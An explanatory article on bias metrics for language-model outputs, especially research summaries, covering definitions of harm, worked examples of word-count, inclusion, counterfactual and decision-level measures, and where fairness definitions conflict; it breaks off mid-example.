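# Bias metrics for text and research summaries written by language models: definitions, uses and blind spots

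## What a bias score for generated text measures

A bias metric is a formula that scores how differently a language model treats or portrays groups of people, based on a set of the model's outputs. Much of the early work scored word representations, pronouns and sentiment labels. Researchers now also score the summaries of medical studies that language models write.

If a model summarises a set of clinical studies and leaves out the patients' ages, every sentence may be true, but a doctor cannot tell from the summary whether the treatment suits a child. A drug that is safe for adults may harm children or do nothing for older people. A score that checks only whether each sentence is true would miss this omission.

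For *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues collected 44 systematic reviews (articles that pool the studies on a question), which drew on roughly 1,200 studies. Each review covered a single age group: children, adults or older adults. For each one, they gave three models the abstracts of its studies and asked for an abstract like the one the reviewers had published. The models were GPT-4.1 Nano, Qwen2.5-14B and Longformer, a 2020 system for long documents. All three are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

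A count of the age terms kept showed the loss, but the usual measures of summary quality barely did. BERTScore, which rates how close two texts are in meaning, gave Longformer 0.80 and GPT-4.1 Nano 0.83 on the adult reviews, although Longformer kept 45% of the age terms in the published reviews and GPT-4.1 Nano kept 81%. FactCC, which checks whether the published abstract supports each sentence of the summary, did worse. It gave Longformer's adult summaries 0.60 and its summaries about older adults 0.41, although the latter kept 95% of their age terms. FactCC can't detect omitted facts because it checks only the sentences in the summary.

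### Groups, bias and two kinds of harm

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines a social group as a part of the population that shares an identity trait, such as age, sex, race, disability or religion. It defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. Most formulas measure the inequality but not its historical causes.

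Unequal treatment is not always unfair. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) imagine a model that prioritizes older adults and young children for flu shots. A formula could label this age bias, but those groups probably face a higher risk, so ignoring age would be unfair to them. Similarly, a summary of a trial in older adults ought to mention older adults.

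Researchers mostly explain what makes a difference harmful using a distinction that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others drew in 2017. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues later used it to classify the field's research in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

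A summary can do representational harm on its own. Two of the subtypes that Gallegos and colleagues list fit research summaries especially well. Erasure leaves out a group's experience, and misrepresentation generalises to a whole group from an incomplete or unrepresentative sample of it.

Allocational harm occurs only when somebody acts on the text. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes trial summaries of 150 to 200 words for clinicians making treatment decisions and payers deciding which drugs to cover. If such a summary misstates who took part in a trial, a patient could lose access to a treatment that works. One text can also do both kinds of harm. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters for two fictitious people. Kelly's letter praised someone "warm and amiable", and Joseph's praised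 a "natural leader and role model". The stereotype is present in Kelly's letter even if nobody acts on it, but allocational harm occurs only if an employer rejects Kelly because of it.

### From documents to a score

Researchers often use one name for both a dataset and a formula for scoring it. CrowS-Pairs, for example, is a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyping than the other, but the name also commonly refers to the formula published with it. Gallegos and colleagues point out that other formulas can be applied to the same sentences.

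The task is what the model has to do, the dataset is the set of test cases, and the metric is the formula for the score. An evaluation applies a metric to a model's outputs on one task and one set of cases. A benchmark is a standardized evaluation that other people can rerun. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The age study applied both BERTScore and a count of age terms to the same summaries, which made two evaluations with very different results.

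Any score for generated text comes out of a chain of six steps, and somebody makes a choice at each.

1. Choose the prompts or documents. Aghaebe and colleagues used real studies, because altered ones would not reflect the conditions of an actual review. Other researchers write template sentences with a blank for a name or a group. This choice settles which groups can show up in the result at all.

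2. Generate the text. The wording of the instructions, the permitted length and the amount of randomness all matter. When Aghaebe and colleagues added a note to the prompt about which population the studies covered, GPT-4.1 Nano kept fewer of the age terms in the adult reviews (62%, down from 81%) and Qwen kept more (93%, up from 78%).

3. Label each output with a scorer, which may be a word list, a classifier, another language model or a person. In the age study, hand-written rules and a language model picked out the age terms. A manual check of 60 annotated abstracts found 59 correct. The scorer also needs something to compare with, and here that was the published review. The study counts a population that the review does not mention as a hallucination, a term that normally means content the source does not support. By that rule, a population that really does appear in one of the underlying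 studies, but not in the review, would still count as invented.

4. Average the labels by group. The researcher has to decide what puts an output in a group: the people a text describes, the person who wrote it, or the person who asked for it. Blodgett and colleagues found papers that used "racial bias" both for what a text expresses and for how a system treats the text's author.

5. Compare the groups. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, distinguish three ways: compare every pair of groups, compare each group with a background such as the whole sample, or feed all the groups into one measure of spread. Longformer kept 91% of age terms for children, 45% for adults and 95% for older adults. The average gap between pairs is 33 percentage points. The average distance from the overall mean is 21, and the range from best to worst is 50. All three are correct.

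6. Aggregate into a single figure, across groups, across documents and sometimes across different faults. Aghaebe and colleagues combined the share of age terms kept with penalties for invented terms and excess length, all at equal weight. On the adult reviews Qwen kept far more terms than Longformer but scored 0 against Longformer's 0.27, because it invented populations and ran long. If the penalties had counted for less than about a fifth of the weight on retention, the order would have reversed.

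Czarnowska and colleagues studied classifiers, not summarisers, but their result applies generally to the last three steps of the chain. They reviewed 146 papers, found 26 metrics that met their criteria, and rewrote 22 of them as a way of scoring each group plus a rule for comparing the scores. Much of the apparent variety among named metrics therefore reflects differences in a few settings. They also warn that a single aggregate figure hides which group produced it. For example, Longformer's average of 77% over the three age groups doesn't show the 45%.

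### Embeddings, probabilities and text

The chain above starts from text, but researchers have also looked for bias further inside the model. Gallegos and colleagues sort bias metrics into three families by what each metric takes from the model.

The oldest family of bias metrics uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences in a model. The Word Embedding Association Test, which is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, can measure whether words for occupations lie closer to masculine words than to feminine ones.

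Another family of metrics uses the probabilities a model assigns to words. The CrowS-Pairs formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, and an ideal model gives the stereotyping sentence the higher probability in exactly half the pairs. Gallegos and colleagues relay the objection that the "anti-stereotype" sentences often correspond to nothing in the real world, so it is not obvious that a fair model should rate them more likely half the time.

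The remaining family of metrics scores generated text. Some count the words that occur near mentions of each group. Others run a toxicity or sentiment classifier over the output, or check it against a list of hurtful words.

This last family, the metrics on generated text, matters most for written analysis. Doan and colleagues note that researchers can't access the internal representations of most large models, especially closed ones, which leaves only the output to measure. The metrics on embeddings and probabilities also have a poor record where researchers can compute them. Gallegos and colleagues cite several studies that found weak or inconsistent links between those scores and bias in an actual application, and they advise against relying on either family alone. More fundamentally, a summary is faulty in relation to its source, so the distance between "child" and "doctor" inside a model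 can't show that a particular summary left out the patients' ages.

Existing text metrics are not well suited to summaries either. Many came from work on open-ended prompts such as "The woman worked as", which have no single correct continuation. A toxicity classifier or a list of slurs would not flag the clinical summary that omits age. A metric for summaries needs a reference to compare the text with, and choosing that reference is a large part of the difficulty.

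### Whether the number means what its name says

A carefully built score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a score measures the concept it is named after, and predictive validity is how well it predicts the outcome people care about. Both ideas come from the social sciences, where researchers routinely measure things they cannot observe directly.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American health care. Health systems used software to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. The software was meant to rank patients by need, but it used predicted future cost as a stand-in for need. Cost depends on how easily a patient can get treatment as well as on how ill the patient is. So the score did not measure need (a failure of construct validity), and Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed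 in health (a failure of predictive validity). Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that establishing it takes argument as well as statistics.

A high score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, may mostly mean that a model reasons well. BBQ consists of questions that invite a stereotyped answer when the text gives no basis for any answer. When Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. This is a problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

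Papers that introduce benchmarks often give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks, on all subjects. Of these, 53.4% offered any evidence of this kind, called construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

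The count of age terms seems to have fairly good construct validity as a measure of whether summaries keep the patients' ages, but its validity is weaker as a measure of whether they treat age groups fairly. Its predictive validity is unknown because Aghaebe and colleagues measured the summaries but not what doctors did after reading them.

### Saying who comes to harm, and how

The demand that a metric should come with a stated harm goes back mainly to Blodgett and colleagues. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology published before May 2020 and compared each paper's stated motive with what its technique measured or tried to fix. Thirty papers cited allocational harms as a motive, but only four papers had a technique that addressed them. Many papers pointed to stereotypes in word embeddings and suggested that these could affect tasks such as résumé screening, but never measured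 the effect. About a third gave no moral reason for concern and often cited system performance instead.

Blodgett and colleagues found that papers used "racial bias" to describe very different things, including embeddings that place African American names near unpleasant words, sentiment systems that give different scores to sentences with different names, and toxicity filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. These affect different people in different ways, and using one label for them all encourages readers to compare scores that are not comparable. The review asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. It also asked them to treat representational harm as bad in itself, to draw on the scholarship about language and social hierarchy, and to work with the communities that the systems affect.

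Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from the decade to January 2025 and found that 82% gave no working definition of bias. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review of work on bias between cultures, reports better results, with 75% of its papers defining bias concretely and 70% identifying the harms. The two figures for definitions are not strictly comparable, because the reviews cover different literatures and Ghosh and Wilson do not accept a formula alone as a definition. Their strictness seems right, since researchers often go straight from a vague idea to a measuring instrument, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*.

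The age study shows why the demand is worthwhile. Aghaebe and colleagues name a representational harm, the loss or distortion of information about age. If a summary omits that a treatment was tested only in adults, the people most at risk are probably the children and eighty-year-olds who receive it anyway. A reader might instead conclude that adults are the ones harmed, because the study's worst retention figure is for adults.

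## The main statistical definitions, with a worked example

Almost every bias metric for generated text measures how far a set of outputs departs from some kind of equality. Two kinds of equality in the survey by Gallegos and colleagues cover most of the measures below. Group fairness requires that a statistic, such as an average score or an error rate, comes out about the same for every group. For any two groups A and B,

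|M(A) − M(B)| ≤ ε

where M is the statistic and ε is the largest gap that somebody is willing to tolerate. Invariance requires that a model's output stays the same when only the group in the input changes. It is close to individual fairness, which requires that two people who are similar with respect to a task get similar results. Two prompts that differ only in "he" and "she" describe two such people.

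All the worked examples use invented numbers. In the first few, a model has summarised 100 articles about research, each quoting one man and one woman at similar length. Results from real models appear with the name of the source that reports them.

### Counting words

The simplest measure counts words. Somebody draws up a list of words for each group, such as "he", "his" and "man" for men, and a program counts how often the words on each list occur in the whole set of summaries. Doan and colleagues also put first names such as Kelly and Joseph on their lists. Dividing each count by the total gives the group's observed share, P(g). The score is the total variation distance (TVD) between these shares and a reference distribution R(g), the shares that the researcher treats as unbiased:

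TVD = ½ × Σ |P(g) − R(g)|, summed over all groups g

Suppose the 100 invented summaries contain 300 male words and 100 female words. The observed shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Measured against equal shares, the distance score is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.5| + |0.25 − 0.5|) = 0.25. A score of 0 would mean that the observed shares match the reference. With two groups and equal reference shares, the score can't exceed 0.5, which is what summaries with only male words would get. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) takes the reference from the source documents instead of assuming equal shares. By that standard, the same summaries would score 0 if three quarters of the gendered words in the articles were male.

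The score would also be 0.25 with 300 female and 100 male words, because the absolute values remove the direction of the difference. The program pools all the summaries before it divides, so 50 summaries that mention only men and 50 that mention only women could together score 0. Replacing total variation with another distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would not fix this, because the pooling comes first. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for measuring bias in language technology, includes this measure and requires users to supply the word lists.

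A variant called stereotypical associations repeats the count using only the texts that contain a given term. Suppose the summaries that contain "surgeon" have 90 male and 10 female words, the summaries that contain "nurse" have 10 male and 90 female words, and no summary contains both terms. The split over all these texts is even, so the word-count distance is 0. But each term scores 0.40 on its own, so the average over the two terms is also 0.40.

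*Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) reports this average for summaries of everyday conversations written by five OpenAI and Google models, all since superseded. The models scored between 0.29 and 0.31. With two genders and equal reference shares, a score of 0.30 corresponds to an average split of 80 to 20. The score doesn't show whether the imbalance came from the models or the conversations.

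The co-occurrence bias score also examines the words around a term, but takes the logarithm of a ratio:

Co-occurrence score = log( P(w | A) / P(w | B) )

Here P(w | A) is the frequency of the word w near terms for group A. If "caring" makes up 2% of the words near female terms and 1% of the words near male terms, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the word is equally common near both. Swapping the groups gives −0.69, so this score does show which group a word leans towards, but averaging the scores of two words that lean in opposite directions makes them offset each other. Gallegos and colleagues add that co-occurrence can't distinguish using a harmful word from mentioning it. A text that criticises a slur therefore counts the same as one that uses it against someone.

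### Counting people

Word counts can mislead about people, because one person may account for many words. Steen and Markert therefore also check whether each person in a document appears in its summary. Let p(A) be the probability that a person from group A who appears in the document also appears in the summary. The odds of inclusion are p(A) / (1 − p(A)), and the score is the largest ratio of odds between any two groups, minus 1:

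Inclusion score = max [ odds(A) / odds(B) ] − 1

In the invented summaries, the man appears in 50 of 100 and the woman in 40 of 100. The odds are 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.0 for men and 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667 for women. The odds ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that men and women were equally likely to appear in a summary.

These same summaries contained 300 male and 100 female words. Women make up 44% of the people in them but only 25% of the gendered words, because the summaries use an average of six gendered words for each man they mention and 2.5 for each woman. The inclusion score measures only whether a person appears, so it misses most of this difference.

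Steen and Markert use odds to compare summarisers that mention different numbers of people. Suppose a terser model kept 10% of the men and 6.9% of the women. The gap would be about 3 percentage points instead of 10, but the odds ratio would again be 1.5. Which model is more biased depends on whether one cares about the odds ratio or about how many women are left out because of the gap.

Because the formula takes a maximum, the score never falls below 0. It therefore does not show which group benefits, and chance differences alone will push it above 0 in almost any finite sample. With more than two groups, it reflects only the most extreme pair.

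Some summaries also mention people who are not in the source. Steen and Markert compare each group's share of these hallucinated people with an equal split, since the source provides no other baseline. If 15 of 20 hallucinated people are men, the total variation distance is again 0.25. A distance of 0 would mean that the model hallucinates men and women equally often. Three men out of four hallucinated people would also give 0.25, because the measure does not account for how often the model hallucinates people overall.

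### Neutrality, skew and stereotype

When a prompt names an occupation but leaves the person's gender open, researchers can record which gender the model picks. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, did this for 40 occupations, using bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns. They counted each remaining text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise, including ties.

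For each occupation, let m be the share of male texts and f the share of female texts. Let s be the share that fits the stereotype of the occupation and a the share that goes against it. Averaging over occupations gives three scores:

Neutrality = average of |m − f|

Skew = average of (m − f)

Stereotype = average of (s − a)

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about nurses, 10 of them male, and 100 about engineers, 90 of them male. Then m − f is −0.8 for nurses and 0.8 for engineers. Neutrality is (0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.8, and skew is (−0.8 + 0.8) / 2 = 0. In both occupations 90% of the stories fit the stereotype and 10% go against it, so the stereotype score is 0.8. Other invented patterns give different combinations:

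| Invented pattern | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses 10% male, engineers 90% male | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Nurses 90% male, engineers 10% male | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Nurses and engineers both 90% male | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nurses and engineers both 50% male | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neutrality score of 0 means an even split in every occupation and, confusingly, a higher score means less neutrality. A skew of 0 means only that the model has no overall lean towards men or women, and a stereotype score of 0 means stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices balance out. For a single occupation, neutrality is twice the total variation distance from equal shares. The 0.8 for nurses here and the 0.40 for "nurse" in the word counts therefore both describe a 90-to-10 split, although the first is a split of texts and the second is a split of words.

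Neutrality scores near zero are hard to interpret because chance deviations from an even split raise the score in either direction. Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts per occupation for some models. With that sample size, a model equally likely to produce either gender would seldom produce exactly 15 of each, and its expected neutrality would be about 0.14. Skew and stereotype don't have this problem, since chance deviations in opposite directions cancel.

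### Sentiment, toxicity and regard

The measures so far depend on who appears in a text. Others compare groups by tone, using a classifier's score for each text.

Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is. Toxicity is roughly how offensive, hateful or threatening it is. Regard is how favourably the text presents the group itself, and Gallegos and colleagues liken it to a score for sentiment and respect. A sentence can rate well on some of these measures and poorly on others. For example, the invented sentence "The nurses were happy to leave the decision to the doctor" has positive sentiment and no toxicity, but it arguably shows low regard for nurses.

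Toxicity is the vaguest of these. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark that covers many tasks, scores it with Perspective API, a Google tool that returns the probability that a text is toxic. The paper gives no more precise definition, partly because it applies one measurement to very different tasks, so in practice toxicity means whatever the chosen classifier detects, including its mistakes. The paper uses Perspective rather than newer and possibly better detectors because researchers had already tested it heavily and knew its limits.

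The usual comparison is the difference between group averages:

Gap = |average score of texts about A − average score of texts about B|

If summaries about men have an average sentiment of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and summaries about women average 0.55, the gap is 0.15. Gaps in regard and toxicity are calculated the same way. A gap of 0 means the averages are equal, but the summaries may still be inaccurate.

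For toxicity, researchers also choose how to combine the scores of several outputs for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes 25 texts for one prompt, of which 24 have a toxicity of 0.1 and one has 0.8. The toxic fraction, the share of texts that score at least 0.5, is 1/25 = 0.04. The toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one such text, is 1 for this prompt. The expected maximum toxicity, the highest score for each prompt averaged over all prompts, is 0.8. To measure bias, researchers must compute these metrics separately for each group and compare the results, so a model that is equally toxic toward every group has a gap of 0.

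Toxicity is a poor measure of bias in summaries because so few summaries are toxic. Bouchard found toxic fractions of at most 0.002 in the conversation summaries, compared with 0.181 to 0.645 when the same models continued phrases selected to provoke toxic text. If the overall fraction is 0.002 and the two groups are the same size, the gap between them cannot exceed 0.004.

A word list can replace the classifier. The HONEST score, for example, is the share of a model's completions that contain a word from a lexicon of hurtful terms. Other lexicons rate each word for qualities such as dominance, sadness or fear. Gallegos and colleagues point out that words that look harmless individually can form a biased sentence, as in the sentence about the nurses.

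### Comparing paired outputs

If summaries about women are gloomier than summaries about men, the reason may be that the source articles were gloomier. A substitution test rules this out by giving the model two versions of the same input that differ only in the words that signal a person's group. Counterfactual fairness for text requires that the output not change significantly between the two versions when the group is irrelevant to the task. The strictest measure requires identical outputs, which Gallegos and colleagues say may be too stringent.

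Bouchard instead measures how similar the paired outputs are. One of the measures adapts ROUGE-L, a standard score for summaries, which uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the outputs have n₁ and n₂ words, the score for the pair simplifies to

Counterfactual ROUGE-L = 2L / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a model summarises the same case notes as "The patient reports severe pain and needs surgery" for a man and "The patient reports pain and anxiety" for a woman. The shared sequence is "the patient reports pain and", so L is 5. The summaries are 8 and 6 words long, so the score is (2 × 5)/(8 + 6) = 10/14, or about 0.71. Unlike with the earlier measures, a higher score means the outputs are more similar. Identical outputs score 1, and outputs with no words in common score 0. Bouchard recommends masking gendered words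 first, so that "he drove his car" and "she drove her car" count as the same.

The two summaries would still score 0.71 if the woman's mentioned surgery and the man's mentioned anxiety. Sentences with opposite meanings can also score high. "The patient needs surgery" and "The patient needs no surgery" score 8/9, or 0.89.

Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the two outputs, the lists of numbers u and v:

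Cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

If the two lists were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the similarity would be 0.6. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0, so zero again means a large difference. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the score depends on which texts the embedding model maps to similar lists.

Counterfactual sentiment parity ignores wording and compares only the tone of the two sets of outputs. For every threshold t between 0 and 1, it takes the share of outputs in each set with a sentiment above t, and then averages the differences:

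Sentiment parity = average over t of |P(S₁ > t) − P(S₂ > t)|

Suppose there are two pairs. In one, the man's summary has a sentiment of 0.9 and the woman's 0.1, and in the other the values are reversed. The men's set and the women's set each contain one 0.9 and one 0.1, so the score is 0, although the substitution changed the sentiment by 0.8 in both pairs. A score of zero means that the two sets have the same distribution of sentiment, not that each person would have got the same tone under a different name.

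A model can score well on sentiment but low on similarity. Bouchard gave GPT-4o pairs of prompts such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". The sentiment score was 0.000, the best possible, but ROUGE-L was only 0.29 and cosine similarity 0.57. On the conversation summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.009 for sentiment, 0.59 for ROUGE-L and 0.90 for cosine similarity.

Bouchard takes the low similarity on the open-ended prompts as a sign that models respond systematically differently to different groups. It may be, but a model that picks its words partly at random also gives different answers to the same prompt. Open-ended prompts leave more room for this variation than requests to summarise a conversation. To attribute the low similarity to gender, one needs to know how similar two answers about men are to each other.

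Steen and Markert build this comparison into their distinguishability score. They start from summaries of the same content with different genders, replace names with markers and make the pronouns neutral. A summary counts as distinguishable if it is more similar on average to the other summaries for its own group than to the summaries for the other group. Then

Distinguishability = 2 × (share of distinguishable summaries) − 1

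If 130 of 200 summaries are distinguishable, the score is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30. A score of 0 means that guessing the group from similarity is no more accurate than a coin toss, and 1 means that the guess is always right. Steen and Markert treat a positive score as a warning sign rather than a harm in itself, because some differences between the summaries may be harmless.

### LangFair as an example of a toolkit

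Software packages now automate many of these calculations. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) describe LangFair, an open-source package they developed at CVS Health, an American healthcare company. Most bias benchmarks come with fixed prompts, but LangFair samples prompts from the application the user wants to check.

LangFair's automatic mode first searches the prompts for words that mention a group. If it finds any, it swaps those words to build counterfactual pairs and collects the model's answers to both versions. If it finds none, it skips the counterfactual measures because the prompts contain no explicit mention of a group that could affect the answers, a condition called fairness through unawareness. It computes toxicity and stereotype scores in either case. The default sentiment classifier is VADER, and LangFair offers four ready-made toxicity classifiers. Users can substitute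 their own classifiers.

LangFair has limited use for research summaries. Its built-in word swaps cover gender, race and ethnicity, so anyone studying age bias has to supply a word list, and Bouchard acknowledges that age and disability are hard to capture with such lists. More fundamentally, LangFair's measures for generated text don't check a summary against the document it summarises.

### Comparing ratings

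Sometimes a model rates people instead of writing about them. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024), for example, models judged résumés and graded essays. Suppose a model reads case summaries for eight patients and rates each patient's suitability for a treatment from 1 to 5. The four women each get 3, and the four men get 1, 1, 5 and 5.

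The mean score gap is the average for one group minus the average for the other:

Mean score gap = mean(A) − mean(B)

Both averages are 3, so the gap is 0, even though the two sets of ratings are completely different.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full distributions. Let P and Q be the shares of each rating among women and men, and let M be the average of P and Q:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

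No rating occurs in both groups, so M is half of P wherever P is above zero, and half of Q wherever Q is above zero. Every logarithm is therefore log₂ 2 = 1, and the divergence is 1, the maximum. A divergence of 0 would mean that the distributions are identical.

The earth mover's distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the ratings of one group to turn them into those of the other. With groups of equal size, one can sort both lists and average the absolute differences:

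EMD = (|3 − 1| + |3 − 1| + |3 − 5| + |3 − 5|) / 4 = 2 rating points

Here too, 0 means identical distributions. The counterfactual sentiment measure above is the same distance applied to sentiment scores.

If all four men had got a 4, the earth mover's distance would have fallen to 1, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would still have been 1, because it depends on how much the two groups' ratings overlap, not how far apart they are. The mean score gap shows which group did better, which neither of these measures does. The earth mover's distance is always at least as large as the absolute value of that gap.

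### When text becomes a decision

Cyberey and colleagues model the decision that follows from a set of ratings as a choice of the k highest-rated candidates. Two common measures then compare the groups:

Demographic parity gap = share of A selected − share of B selected

Equal opportunity gap = share of qualified A selected − share of qualified B selected

Suppose the clinic can treat two of the eight patients. Both places go to the men with a 5. The demographic parity gap between women and men is 0/4 − 2/4 = −0.5, although the mean score gap was 0. (The measure that Cyberey and colleagues propose instead, the rank-biserial correlation, compares every woman with every man and is also 0 here.)

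Now suppose the clinic can treat six patients. All four women and the two men with a 5 get places, so the demographic parity gap is 4/4 − 2/4 = 0.5. The same ratings disadvantage women when there are few places and men when there are many. No measure computed from the ratings alone can reflect this, because which group is disadvantaged depends on the number of places.

To measure equal opportunity, someone also has to establish independently who qualifies. Suppose doctors consider two of the women and the two men with a 5 suitable for the treatment. With two places, the equal opportunity gap is 0/2 − 2/2 = −1. With six places, it is 2/2 − 2/2 = 0, even though the demographic parity gap is 0.5. An equal opportunity gap of zero means that the qualified members of both groups are selected at equal rates, whereas demographic parity compares the selection rates of the whole groups.

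The equal opportunity gap is the same size as the gap in false negative rates. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the system wrongly rejects, while false positives are unqualified people whom it wrongly selects. Bouchard recommends comparing false negatives when a decision helps people, as treatment does, and false positives when it punishes them.

Neither gap can be computed from a research summary alone. Both also require a record of the choices that people made with it.

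### Inputs and blind spots

The table lists what each measure needs and a difference that it misses even if every label is correct.

| Measure | Input it needs | Difference it cannot register |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count distance | Texts, a word list for each group, reference shares | Separate texts about men and women that balance out overall |
| Stereotypical associations | The same, plus a list of terms to check | Imbalances in texts that contain none of the terms |
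| Co-occurrence score | Texts, word lists, terms to check | Whether a text uses a harmful word or criticises it |
| Inclusion odds ratio | Sources and summaries, with every person identified and assigned to a group | How much a summary says about each person, and what |
| Hallucination distance | The same | How often the model invents people |
| Neutrality | Texts sorted by occupation and gender | Whether the imbalance follows the stereotype or reverses it |
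| Skew | The same | Opposite imbalances in different occupations |
| Stereotype | The same, plus the stereotype for each occupation | An equal lean towards men in stereotypically male and female occupations, if there are as many of each |
| Gap in sentiment, toxicity or regard | Texts sorted by group, a classifier | Missing or false facts that leave the tone unchanged |
| Counterfactual ROUGE-L and cosine similarity | Pairs of outputs from inputs that differ only in the group | Which group got the worse output, and faults that both outputs share |
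| Counterfactual sentiment parity | The same, plus a sentiment classifier | Changes within pairs that cancel across the set |
| Distinguishability | Several summaries per group of the same content, a similarity measure | Which group the difference harms, if any |
| Mean score gap | A rating for each person, sorted by group | Differences in spread around the same average |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The same | How far apart ratings are once they no longer overlap |
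| Earth mover's distance | The same | Which group has the higher ratings |
| Demographic parity gap | A decision for each person, sorted by group | Whether the people selected were qualified |
| Equal opportunity gap | The same, plus an independent judgement of who is qualified | Unequal treatment of unqualified people |

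## Where the definitions conflict

A summary can score almost perfectly on one of these definitions and badly on another. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic, so a better model would not remove them. Others come from disagreement about what fair treatment requires.

### Equal shares or the shares in the source

The word-count distance depends on a reference distribution, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Steen and Markert counted the gendered words in XSum, a collection of news articles, and found that 74% were male. Suppose a model summarises the XSum articles and 75% of the gendered words in its summaries are male. The distance from equal shares is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.50| + |0.25 − 0.50|) = 0.25, half of the worst possible score. The distance from the shares in the source articles is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.74| + |0.25 − 0.26|) = 0.01.

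Of the 0.25 distance from equal shares, 0.24 was already in the articles, and the model added only 0.01. A model that kept every female word would have to drop about 65% of the male ones to score 0 against equal shares, and its distance from the source would then be 0.24.

The case for equal shares is that many readers see only the summary, and a model that copies the imbalance of its sources passes it on to them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses equal shares for this measure. Steen and Markert call that a valid perspective but reject it for summaries, because it requires a model to counteract its sources and so misreport them. They ask only that a summariser not amplify the bias in its input, and they don't claim that this standard suits every purpose. In their simulation, a deliberately sexist summariser scored better against equal shares than one that picked sentences at random.

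The argument for using the source as the baseline seems even stronger for research summaries. If 74% of the people in a trial were men, a summary that gave the sexes equal space could lead a doctor to overestimate how much evidence there is about women. A metric based on equal shares would give that summary a better score for hiding an imbalance the doctor needs to know about.

But comparing a summary with its sources can't detect bias in the choice of sources. A faithful summary of studies that included only men scores 0, and if the model also searched for the studies, the score doesn't reflect any bias in that search. It therefore makes sense to report both the summary's distance from the sources and the sources' distance from equal shares.

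Open-ended prompts have no source text to compare the output with, so evaluators have to choose between equal shares and the shares in some population as the reference. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, describe this as an open question for searches such as "CEO", where the target could be equal numbers of men and women or the actual proportions where the user lives. Suppose 10% of a country's chief executives are women, and 30% of the executives in a model's stories are. The distance is 0.20 from either reference, but the model shows too few women compared with equal shares and too many compared with the country's actual share.

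### Error rates or predictive value

When somebody uses a text to sort people, there is a conflict that mathematicians can prove. It became well known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an identity that holds within any group:

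FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who have the property that the model is trying to detect.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the property.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the property whom the model flags.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the property whom the model misses.

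If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR has to differ too. Suppose a model reads patients' notes and ends each summary with "high risk" or "low risk" of returning to hospital. For both older and younger patients, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2, but half of the older patients return and only a fifth of the younger ones. With 1,000 invented patients in each group, the numbers are:

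| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and return | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not return | 100 | 40 |
| Do not return | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

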